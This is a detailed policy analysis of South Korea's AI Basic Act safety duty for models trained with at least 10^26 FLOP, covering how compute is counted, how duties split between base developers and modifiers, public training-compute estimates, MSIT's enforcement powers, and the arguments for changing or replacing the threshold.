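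The guidelines also cover modifiers that do not know and cannot estimate the original model's total compute. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier compares its own compute with a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The programming company would be just below this figure too, so it would know its position without asking the base developer. In Korea, it could not know its position without asking.

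The EU can exempt such a company because another company is already responsible. The base model is at almost ten times the EU threshold, so its developer already has to assess and reduce systemic risks unless it rebuts the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The base model is just below Korea's threshold, so if MSIT adopted the one-third criterion alone, neither company would have duties under Article 32.

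This gap affects base models that took between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. A company could modify one of these models enough to take the total past the Korean threshold while using less than a third of the base model's training compute. If the base model took B operations, the modification must use at least 10^26 − B to reach the threshold, which is less than a third of B only when B is greater than 7.5 × 10^25. For smaller base models, any modification that takes the total past the threshold also uses more than a third.

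The two rules can also differ in the other direction. If a company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it uses 80% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider in the EU. The total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modified model does not reach the Korean threshold.

### Dividing the duties between developer and modifier

BSA wants to limit a modifier's duties to the risks created by its own changes. Similarly, in the EU, a modifier that becomes a provider of a general-purpose model generally has to document only its changes. BSA's proposal is fair to the programming company, but in Korea it would leave the rest of the model unexamined, because the base developer has no duty to assess it. If the base model could already help someone build a weapon, Article 32 would not require either company to look for that danger.

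BSA also argues that a base developer should not automatically be held responsible for risks from someone else's fine-tuning. That seems right, especially if the base developer published its model and does not know who modified it. CCIA takes a similar position on high-impact AI. If a customer adapts a general-purpose system for a sensitive use that the developer never intended, CCIA wants the customer to take over the developer's obligations, because the customer controls the final application.

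A better division of responsibility would have the modifier test the whole finished model and the base developer supply the information that tests cannot reveal. The programming company doesn't need the original training data to test whether its model explains how to make a weapon, but it should know which dangerous abilities the base developer found and tried to suppress, since fine-tuning can weaken those protections. A short requirement to pass on such findings would help more than a rule that assigns all the work to one company.

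Korea's rules on high-impact AI already offer a precedent for this. Under the draft decree of September 2025, a company that used another developer's system could request the information it needed, and CCIA notes that developers were expected to cooperate. According to Eichen, the final rules also let a company adopt the developer's safety measures, but only if it has not materially modified the system. The programming company could not rely on the rule about safety measures, so a right to information would be more useful to it.

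### Whether the duties should apply to models or systems

The industry's proposals also depend on whether Article 32 regulates AI systems or the models underlying them. The Act applies the duties to systems, which the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, calls the principal subject of regulation. BSA and CCIA want the duties to apply to models. BSA's reason is that the rule focuses on training compute. CCIA adds that a rule for systems mixes the compute of training, fine-tuning and deployment, and makes companies repeat the same risk assessment for every system built on one model.

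A developer might use one covered model in a chatbot, a programming tool and an assistant that can operate a web browser. With quarterly updates, assessing each product separately would require twelve assessments a year, and much of the work on the model itself would be identical. The guidelines already prevent the worst duplication by exempting customers that use the model without substantially modifying it, so hundreds of companies with translation apps would not each have to submit a report.

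But assessing only the model would miss some of the danger. The chatbot can only give bad advice, while the assistant could act on it by sending messages, buying goods or deleting files. A developer can also add filters to one product but not another. It therefore makes sense to assess the shared model once, then add a shorter assessment for each product that gives it new tools, users or safeguards.

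MSIT could probably arrange this in a notice, because Article 32(3) lets the minister specify how companies carry out their duties. Replacing "systems" with "models" throughout the decree, as CCIA proposed, is more doubtful because a decree cannot change the subject of a duty that the Assembly wrote into the Act. That change may be unnecessary, however, because a language model with even a simple interface fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system, at least in CSET's translation.

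CCIA's draft would also limit the duties to base models and exclude all fine-tuned models derived from them. This would protect ordinary customers but reward developers for moving computation from pretraining to fine-tuning. A company could train a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and improve it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the company could claim that the base model was below the threshold and that the finished model was only a fine-tuned version. An exemption for small modifications by other companies would protect the same customers without letting developers avoid the duties this way.

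## Whether any existing model meets the Korean test

At his briefing two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyung-man of MSIT said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the standard for Article 32. The Korea Herald reported this as the government's belief. SBS News, in *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026), described the same briefing in softer terms, reporting that "virtually" no model on the market had reached the standard and become subject to immediate regulation. None of the reports from these two outlets and ZDNet Korea mentions a model that MSIT had examined. The ministry has apparently not repeated, explained or withdrawn the statement since.

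The statement is surprising because outside analysts had already put at least two models above 10^26 FLOP.

### Public estimates of training compute

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, an American non-profit institute that keeps a database of AI models. By its estimates, the first model in the database to exceed 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, eleven months before Kim's statement. The highest estimate it had published by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's next model, Grok 4. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP also includes some well-known models that fall below the Korean threshold.

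| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the Korean threshold | Epoch AI's grade for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Low precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Low precision |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | High precision |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% | High precision |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% | Low precision |

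The grades reflect different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI knew Nemotron-4's parameter count and dataset size, so it could use the standard formula. It inferred the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro from the model's benchmark scores. It gave no figure for GPT-4.1, but judged that its training compute exceeded 10^25 because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

This uncertainty matters more for models near the threshold. The estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, but the model would reach it under a broad counting rule if OpenAI used another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that the estimate misses, for instance on synthetic data.

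Epoch AI also projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the number grew at a steady rate from one in February 2025 to 30 at the start of 2027, there would have been roughly five or six when Kim spoke. The projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate.

The largest runs may have grown too. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. One more year at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 25 times the Korean threshold. But developers do not have to put their extra compute into a single model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4,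 and reports that big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. The Korean draft notice does not settle whether such experiments count.

More recent work does not settle whether any individual model meets the test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers, including OpenAI, have for research, training and running finished models. Total capacity sets an upper limit on what a company could have used for one model, but for the largest developers the limit is too high to be useful. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, reaches 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation.

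### Which explanation fits

The decree's other two conditions are the most plausible explanation, since they would let Kim accept that Grok 4 was above 10^26 FLOP and still say that it did not meet the standard. SBS reports that MSIT would also consider the AI's "design goals" and its degree of risk. Design goals are not among the decree's conditions, and a press briefing is not a sufficient legal basis for MSIT to exempt a model because its developer intended it for harmless uses.

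The technology condition is the weaker of the two grounds for excluding Grok 4. Transformer notes that assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run, and that some observers suspected xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. A company could use this to argue that its model was large but not state of the art, but that argument is hard to make for a model that performs about as well as the best ones.

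The remaining condition is risk. Kim described the duty as a precaution against future AI, which suggests that MSIT did not yet see a broad and serious risk in any existing model. This is an inference, since the ministry has never said so about a particular system. If it is correct, MSIT reads the condition rather strictly, even though the Korean word in the decree covers a mere concern that harm may occur.

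Doubt about outside estimates is a weaker explanation. MSIT may well hesitate to impose duties based on a private institute's calculation, but its 2025 guideline accepted theoretical estimation as a method, and the estimate for Grok 4 exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. MSIT also relies on Epoch AI when the results are favourable. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that on 11 August 2026 MSIT announced that Epoch AI had added four Korean models to its list of notable models, and presented this as proof of the country's competitiveness. Being listed does not confirm a model's compute figures, but MSIT would find it hard to dismiss Epoch AI's database as unreliable after citing its list.

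The statement also cannot rest on which systems are available in Korea, because Kim was speaking of AI at home and abroad. Availability has since become important for Mythos, a model with expert-level ability to find weaknesses in software, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The US government restricted its export, then partly lifted the controls. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon conceded in the National Assembly on 23 October that Korea had no access to it, according to 이 (2026), in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*. Cooley explains that the Act applies to foreign AI that affects users or markets in Korea. A model without Korean users may therefore be outside the Act even if it meets all three conditions.

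MSIT may also not have checked. No developer had to submit a safety report to the ministry before Kim spoke, because the duties had not yet taken effect. Anything he knew about foreign models must have come from public sources or from companies that volunteered it.

### How MSIT could learn a foreign model's compute

MSIT cannot treat the absence of submissions as evidence that no model has passed 10^26 FLOP, because developers decide for themselves whether Article 32 covers their systems.

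MSIT's strongest power is the fact-finding investigation under Article 40. According to Shin & Kim, the minister may open one after learning of an actual or suspected breach of the safety duty, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. An official who read that Grok 4 had probably taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and found no submission from xAI, would have some reason for suspicion. The official would also need grounds for thinking that the model met the other conditions, because high compute alone is not a breach. The company could object that MSIT was investigating to find out whether any duty existed, whereas Shin & Kim describe the purpose of an investigation as ensuring that companies within the law's scope comply.

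Asia Business Daily reported that MSIT had the article on its investigation power added to the bill at a single subcommittee meeting in November 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that companies then complained that one investigation could cripple a start-up, and that the government promised to soften the clause by decree. The draft decree listed cases in which MSIT may skip an investigation. During the grace period, MSIT investigates only exceptional cases, and an undisclosed compute total hardly qualifies as one.

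It would be less confrontational to ask the company's domestic representative, if it has one. According to the International Trade Administration, the grounds for appointing one include not only revenue and user numbers but also a fine from MSIT for defying a suspension or corrective order. This last ground could eventually apply to a foreign research group that meets none of the size criteria, but MSIT would first have to investigate, order and fine the group abroad without the representative who should make those steps easier.

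Tests by Korea's AI Safety Institute would help in assessing the risk condition, since they can measure how well a model attacks a computer network. They reveal almost nothing about how many operations the developer used to train the model. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute has evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for offensive hacking, but none before release. Korea has no legal or institutional channel for obtaining a model in advance, and MSIT did not tell the newspaper whether it would create one. In the United States, five developers take part in government tests before release, and in August 2026 the White House discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models.

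MSIT could get a better figure with little effort by asking developers for the compute estimate they give the European Commission, broken down by stage because the Korean total may differ. It could ask informally today, but it could probably require developers to provide the estimate only if the government introduced a duty to report every system above the Korean threshold.

### What Korean developers can train

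For Korean models, MSIT has much better information because the government supplies many of the chips. Its national foundation-model project supports teams that develop large models independently of foreign ones, and eliminates some teams in evaluations every six months until 2027. Shin & Kim list four teams and their models from the first half of 2026: Motif Technologies with Motif-3, LG AI Research with K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom with A.X K2, and Upstage with Solar Open2 250B.

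According to OhmyNews, Bae told President Lee Jae-myung on 16 July 2026 that each participating company had received 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000. Other reports of the briefing give the number per company as 735. One of them, Segye Ilbo's *한국, 독자 AI로 세계 2강 도전…'모두의 AI'로 판 키운다*, adds that it had previously been 500. Either 753 or 735 presumably has its last two digits swapped. In October, Bae spoke of about 1,000 chips per company.

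These numbers allow a rough calculation of how long a team would need to reach the threshold. It assumes a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per B200 for dense calculations with 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, and a single uninterrupted run on all of a team's government-supplied chips. With 753 chips, the speed is

753 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 148 million seconds, or 4.7 years. With 10,000 chips, they take about 11 million seconds, or just under 130 days.

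| B200 chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Compute in six months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.0 years | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 735 | 4.8 years | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 753 | 4.7 years | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 129 days | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The discrepancy between 735 and 753 chips hardly affects the training times, but the assumptions about speed matter more. Using Nvidia's higher peak speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the numbers, would halve all the times in the table. Training with 8-bit numbers could also roughly halve them. At 30% utilisation, however, 753 chips would need 6.2 years. A team may also own or rent chips besides those from the government, so the calculation shows what the public support allows, not the most that a large company such as SK Telecom could do.

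Even so, the project's current models are very probably well below the Korean threshold. A team that used all 753 chips for a full six-month stage would reach about 11% of it. Solar Open2's size also suggests a shortfall. Judging by its name, the model has 250 billion parameters. If all of them were active for every token, Upstage would have needed about 67 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, and more if only some were active. Shin & Kim's briefing on the four models gives no compute figures, so these limits stand in for proper estimates.

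Training for six months on 753 chips would, however, just exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. A Korean developer that offered such a model in Europe might therefore have to notify the Commission, even though South Korea's own safety duty did not apply to the model.

Models with small compute totals can still be harmful. In July, Bae announced a model for finding security vulnerabilities, planned for use in the public sector by the end of the year. Developers would build it by fine-tuning existing Korean models on security data, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). Fine-tuning a base model of about 10^25 FLOP will leave the total far below the threshold, however good the model becomes at finding weaknesses that an attacker could use.

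### The planned frontier model

The first Korean system to reach 10^26 FLOP may well come from a project that the government finances. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, describes a plan to combine about 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion won from private investors and provide at least 10,000 chips. Bae first considered giving the work to the two winners of the existing project, but dropped the idea because such a large increase in support could look like favouritism. The government now intends to choose a developer through a new competition and invest in the venture instead of paying a grant. It has not decided on the venture's legal form or the public share.

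Bae told legislators that the existing project's models have 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters and that the new one would have 2 trillion to about 10 trillion, as 이 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*. Whether the new model passes the threshold would also depend on the number of training tokens. If it had 2 trillion parameters and 5% were active for each token, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. With 10 trillion parameters and the same active share, the developer would need about 33 trillion.

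The 130-day figure is also only approximate for this project, because it is unclear which chip will be used. Four days after the July briefing, Bae specified 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, at a hardware cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). A chip twice as fast as the B200 would shorten the run to about 64 days. In July Bae suggested that 10,000 chips would make Mythos-level performance possible, but in October he was more cautious, saying that resources were only one of several requirements.

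If the project succeeds, MSIT will have to enforce Article 32 against a venture in which the state is an investor. Bae has said that the project's failure could seriously affect the national economy and that the government must make it succeed. An official deciding whether the model posed a broad and serious risk would therefore have an obvious reason to find that it did not. An assessment by people outside the ministry would be more convincing.

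The plan also makes it harder for MSIT to maintain that no foreign model meets the test. Bae thinks a model of Mythos's class requires about 10,000 of the newest chips. Even if only half of them worked on the main run and were no faster than a B200, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 260 days. He has also said of frontier models that "they're almost like nuclear weapons", which is hard to reconcile with a finding that they pose no broad and serious risk. On the minister's own account, Mythos probably meets all three conditions, although Anthropic is not known to have published its training compute. Mythos may fall outside Article 32 only because it is not available in Korea, and that would change if Anthropic opened it to Korean customers.

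## Who can change the threshold, and the arguments for changing it

The government, which wants to invest in Korea's first frontier model, can change the 10^26 threshold without a vote in the National Assembly, because Article 32 leaves the number to a presidential decree. Only the Assembly can replace training compute with another criterion, because the Act makes compute the test. MSIT could change the rule for counting compute on its own once its notice is in force.

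### How Korea changes a notice, a decree and an act

A notice is the easiest to change. MSIT publishes a draft, normally for at least 20 days, submits any new burden on business for review, and issues the final version without a cabinet vote. But a new counting rule in a notice can have the same effect as a new threshold. The company in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 1.5 × 10^25 on synthetic data. If MSIT stopped counting the compute used for synthetic data, that company would benefit as much as if the cabinet raised the threshold by 17%.

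The cabinet must approve any change to the number itself. MSIT drafts the amendment, consults other ministries and publishes the text for at least 40 days of comment, unless special circumstances justify a shorter period. The draft then goes through regulatory and legal review, a meeting of vice-ministers and a cabinet meeting before the president promulgates it.

The original decree took 136 days from MSIT's first draft in September 2025 to its entry into force, and 71 days from the start of the formal comment period. The first amendment was a little faster, taking effect 61 days after publication. According to Shin & Kim, MSIT published it on 21 May 2026 and accepted comments until 19 June. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) confirms that the new rules took effect on 21 July. Both times, the government had a deadline because provisions of the Act were about to take effect. An amendment to the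 threshold would have no such deadline and could take longer.

The 2026 amendment evidently did not change the threshold. The changes that Shin & Kim describe concern AI-vulnerable groups, public procurement, subsidies for users, venture capital and the founding of AI research institutes. MSIT was writing the detailed rules that the Assembly had delegated in its December 2025 amendment to the Act, none of which concerned Article 32.

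A bill to amend the Act must go through committee and pass a full session of the Assembly before the president promulgates it. The December amendment combined nine bills, according to an MSIT statement reported by MLex (2025). The Assembly passed it on 30 December, and the government promulgated it three weeks later. But it mostly gave a legal basis to plans the government had already announced, and a new safety criterion would probably cause more argument. ZDNet Korea notes that the Assembly debated the original Act for more than four years, although only one member voted against it.

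Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved another amendment on 13 October 2026 and that it takes effect in April 2027. The amendment requires organisations that create training data in government projects to share that data on a public platform, with exceptions that include trade secrets and personal information. The article mentions no change to the compute test.

### How much freedom the cabinet has

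Article 32 sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the threshold. The cabinet could lower it to 10^23 FLOP, which would exclude very few advanced systems, so almost every case would depend on the technology and risk conditions. A company that came under the duty because of this change could hardly argue that the cabinet lacked the power to choose a number, but it could argue that the Assembly had delegated too much, since the Korean constitution requires an Act to define the scope of what it leaves to a decree.

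The cabinet could also raise the threshold to keep the state-backed model below it. On 10,000 B200 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 129 days, roughly twice as long as the 2026 decree amendment took. MSIT could propose a threshold of 10^27 after training had begun and have it in force before the run reached 10^26. There is no sign that the government plans this, but MSIT, which promotes the model, would also draft the amendment.

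The public could object during the comment period. The Assembly can examine a decree and tell the government that it departs from the Act, but cannot veto the decree. The Assembly's only sure remedy is to amend the Act, for example by writing a maximum threshold into Article 32.

### The EU, California and New York

In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 through a delegated act, which lets it amend or supplement parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. An objection from either stops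 the change. The Commission can revise its guidelines on counting compute without this procedure, because they are not binding.

California's statute sets the threshold, so only the legislature can change it, with the governor's signature. The Department of Technology assesses the definitions every year and makes recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027. If legislators adopted a recommendation in the 2027 session, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. New York's statute also sets its threshold, so the state's new AI office may clarify what counts but cannot change the number.

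| Rule | Who can change it | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Korea: compute as the criterion | National Assembly | The president can return the bill, but the Assembly can override this |
| Korea: 10^26 and the two further conditions | President, after cabinet deliberation | Courts, if the decree exceeds the Act |
| Korea: counting rule in the draft notice | MSIT | Courts, if the notice exceeds the Act or decree |
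| EU: 10^25 | European Commission | European Parliament or Council |
| California and New York: 10^26 | State legislature and governor | The governor can veto the bill, but the legislature can override this |

The speed of changing a threshold matters because a fixed number quickly becomes outdated. At a forum in the Assembly covered by ZDNet Korea, an education ministry official said that AI was changing too fast for legislators to put every detail into law. Korea's procedure for changing the threshold is the fastest of these, since even an uncontested delegated act in the EU normally has to wait three months after the Commission adopts it. But legislators can also act quickly when they already agree, as in New York, which replaced its 2025 law in March 2026, before the original rules had taken effect.

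The EU's process for changing the threshold is slower but gives better control. The Commission must justify a change by the state of the art, and elected politicians can block it. Korea could add both safeguards to Article 32 without moving the threshold into the Act. Legislators might list the factors the cabinet must consider and require it to publish an estimate of how many systems each proposed threshold would cover, which MSIT did not do for 10^26.

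A quick procedure can also create uncertainty for developers. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, start training, and learn two months later that the threshold is now 5 × 10^25. It would then have to assess risks that it should have considered before training. The cabinet could avoid this by applying a lower threshold only to systems whose training begins after the amendment takes effect. If the threshold rises instead, a company may have paid for a compliance programme it no longer needs, but advance notice is probably enough protection against that.

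### What the working group is considering

MSIT began reviewing the Act two months after it took effect. On 25 March 2026, it held the first meeting of a working group of about 40 experts, split into three divisions: academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that critics had called the Act too vague for companies to apply and too weak on public safety and human rights.

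At this meeting, the ministry listed five changes that would require amending the Act, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026). One would base the safety duty on actual risk instead of cumulative compute. The others concerned a legal definition of "deployer", a narrower rule on deepfakes, the scope and registration of high-impact AI, and the publication of impact assessments for public-sector AI. The ministry presented all five as examples from earlier consultations, not as a settled agenda, though people in the industry expected the discussions to stay close to the list.

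BSA, which takes part in the working group, expects the group to examine whether a cumulative compute threshold "is still an appropriate criterion", whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them.

No finding on compute is publicly known. The divisions were to produce first drafts by June and reconcile them in the third quarter. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reports that a smaller team began turning the results into legal text in September. An official at the National Information Society Agency, which runs the drafting work, said the team might write two or more versions of an article where opinions differed sharply. The team is also looking at AI agents, AI in robots and other machines, and the main issues in pending bills. MSIT planned to take its proposals to the presidential AI strategy committee and begin the changes in the fourth quarter of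 2026.

That committee met on 6 November and approved a framework for AI legislation. Under the framework, OhmyNews reports, ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. They should give companies clear criteria, but act immediately when a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights is confirmed and the law has a clear gap. OhmyNews mentions no decision on Article 32. If the working group recommends a new safety criterion, ministries following the framework would first consider adding it to the existing Act.

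By 19 October, Assembly members and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI since the current Assembly opened in 2024, though the committee classed only 15 as bills on AI safety and trust. 안 describes amendments to the AI Basic Act that members introduced in the summer of 2026. None is reported to change the compute threshold, but two would make it less important. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate dangerous models whatever their training compute. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to other systems, regardless of the size of the model it is built on.

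### Industry, civil society and the ministry

Companies have asked for delay and clarity more often than for a different threshold. In December 2025, BSA (2025) urged MSIT to suspend the duties on businesses in general. In August 2026, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice until the working group has finished and MSIT has settled the resulting amendments, and then to consult again. BSA argues that companies would otherwise prepare documents and procedures that they might soon have to replace.

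This argument has some merit for the few companies with systems near or above 10^26 FLOP. Other companies don't need to prepare for the notice, at least if MSIT is right that no existing system meets the test. Delay also hurts the companies that BSA wants to protect, because Article 32 already applies and, without a binding counting rule, they must decide for themselves what belongs in the total. MSIT could issue a short notice on counting now and leave the more disputed rules on modification and incident reports until after the review.

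The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent MSIT 19 requests, according to 조 in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*. Among other things, it asked for more specific rules on high-performance and high-impact AI and for any expansion of regulation to be predictable. Overall, it argues that duties should match the actual risk and each company's role. This argument sounds close to the change on MSIT's list, but none of the reported requests is to abolish the compute threshold.

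Civil society groups have criticised the Act as too weak. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reports their complaint that the regulation is "virtually non-existent". The complaint was mainly about the narrow scope of high-impact AI, the exclusion of organisations that merely use AI, and the delay in fines. Under the draft decree, hospitals, employers and banks that use AI in diagnosis, hiring or lending would not have to explain this use. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network added that the Act, unlike the EU's, prohibits nothing.

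The same complaint applies to Article 32, since MSIT itself says the safety duty covers nobody. But a lower compute threshold would do little about the groups' own examples. One is Hyundai Steel's use of robot dogs at a plant, which critics described as a tool for monitoring workers. Such a system can harm workers' privacy even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP. The Assembly would help workers more by adding workplace surveillance to the list of high-impact fields or by imposing duties on the employer.

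MSIT defends a light approach. The International Trade Administration describes MSIT's policy as "minimum regulation", and Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports that minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected calls for slower AI development because Korea was in no position to slow down. Bae wants companies to take responsibility for safety without slowing development. Speaking about labels for AI-generated content, Choi Woo-seok, the MSIT official in charge of AI safety and trust, told the Assembly forum that the government should design rules carefully because they are hard to undo.

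His warning applies less well to the compute threshold, because the government can raise the number by decree within a few months but cannot undo harm from a model it failed to examine. The stronger argument for minimum regulation is that a low threshold would make officials and companies spend their limited time on many systems that pose little danger. That argument is about where to set the threshold, though, and it depends on an estimate of how many systems each number would cover.

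MSIT has also said that a company would have to run tens of thousands of GPUs for months to reach the threshold, so in practice no Korean company is subject to the rule. That description fits older chips, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations. The same number of B200s would need about 64 days, and faster chips will shorten this further. ZDNet Korea reports a growing consensus that the government will have to redesign the criterion to make it effective.

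### Is compute a good measure of danger?

ITIF, the Washington think tank that published 김 and 오마르's paper, makes the most detailed case against the threshold. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute measures the resources a developer used, not what happens when people use the model. A threshold that captures large language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Developers can also change a model's impact considerably with a little fine-tuning.

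These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone. The decree adds two other conditions, but they cannot bring in dangerous systems below the compute threshold. The high-impact rules cover some of these systems, such as a vision model that police use to identify suspects, but not a small general-purpose model that gives unusually good advice on making a weapon, unless someone uses it in one of the listed fields.

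ITIF wants the Assembly to delete compute from Article 32 and authorise Korea's AI Safety Institute to evaluate models after release. The institute would test models in high-impact fields, track failures and publish its findings. Such tests can reveal problems that developers miss in the laboratory, because a model may behave differently in a hospital or a bank. But they come too late for some of the dangers that Article 32 is meant to prevent. If a developer publishes a model's parameters and the institute later finds that the model helps people attack power stations, nobody can recall the copies.

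The proposal also leaves a gap in responsibility. An evaluation gives the government information about a model, but Article 32 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life. If the Assembly removed the compute criterion without adding another, the law would no longer specify which developers have that duty. Evaluation by the institute would therefore work better as an addition to the compute criterion than as a replacement for it.

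### Better methods and faster chips

ITIF also argues, correctly, that progress in chips and algorithms quickly makes thresholds outdated, but the two have different effects. Better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models it would once have covered. More developers can afford large training runs as chips get faster and cheaper, so the same threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional.

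Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the government wants it to track. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch only the largest training runs would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP over the same period, which is 1,000 times the lower figure.

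The safety duty is meant to guard against AI that escapes human control, which is a reason for the threshold to track abilities. An older model may become somewhat less dangerous if others have used similar models to repair the software it could attack, so the threshold need not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given ability. But this gives little support for raising the threshold. The technology condition can already exclude systems far behind the frontier, depending on how MSIT reads it.

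The obvious lower threshold is the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Developers that offer their models in Europe already estimate whether they exceed it, so checking it for Korea would take little extra work. If Korea adopted it, all six models in the earlier table would meet the compute condition, and MSIT would have to say openly whether their risks were broad and serious. The change could also affect the teams in Korea's national foundation-model project, whose government-supplied chips are just enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. That makes lowering the threshold politically harder, although a team would have a safety duty only if its system also met the other two conditions.

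### Compute spent when people use a model

A developer can also improve results without further training by using more compute when the model answers. The model may reason through a problem step by step, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. This extra compute does not count toward the Korean threshold, because the Act refers to compute used for training. ZDNet Korea's report on the working group wrongly describes the 10^26 figure as the number of operations an AI needs to complete a particular task.

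The same model can use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP stays below the training-compute threshold in both cases, even if only the longer process lets it find a serious weakness in a bank's software.

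Adding this compute to the training total would not solve the problem. The model would pass 10^26 FLOP after ten million such tasks, but it would be no more dangerous on the last task than on the first. A popular chatbot could also pass the threshold by answering many easy questions. A limit on compute per task would make more sense, but users often choose how long the model works, and anyone who downloads the model can change that setting. The developer therefore could not know in advance whether customers would exceed the limit.

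Tests can account for this better than a compute count can. If evaluators give the model as much time and as many attempts as a determined user might, they can find out what it is able to do. The present rule is weak here because Article 32 does not require developers to run such tests on systems trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. For a covered system, the duty to assess risks over the whole life cycle should already include long reasoning and repeated attempts.

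### What could replace compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably ask that any substitute work as early and be as easy to measure. User numbers are fairly easy to count, but only after release, and a model for designing viruses could be dangerous with only ten users. Capability tests are a much closer measure of danger, and developers can run them on saved copies of a model during training to get a warning before training ends. But those results come too late for developers to decide before training whether to set up a risk management system.

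"Actual risk", the alternative on MSIT's list, is even harder to know in advance. It could also make the rule broader, which its supporters in industry probably don't expect. If the Assembly deleted only the compute condition, every system now covered would remain covered, and advanced systems below 10^26 FLOP could be covered too. Many more developers would have to decide whether the risk condition applied, because most could no longer rule themselves out with a simple compute calculation. The change would reduce the burden on companies only if the new definition of risk were much narrower than the present one.

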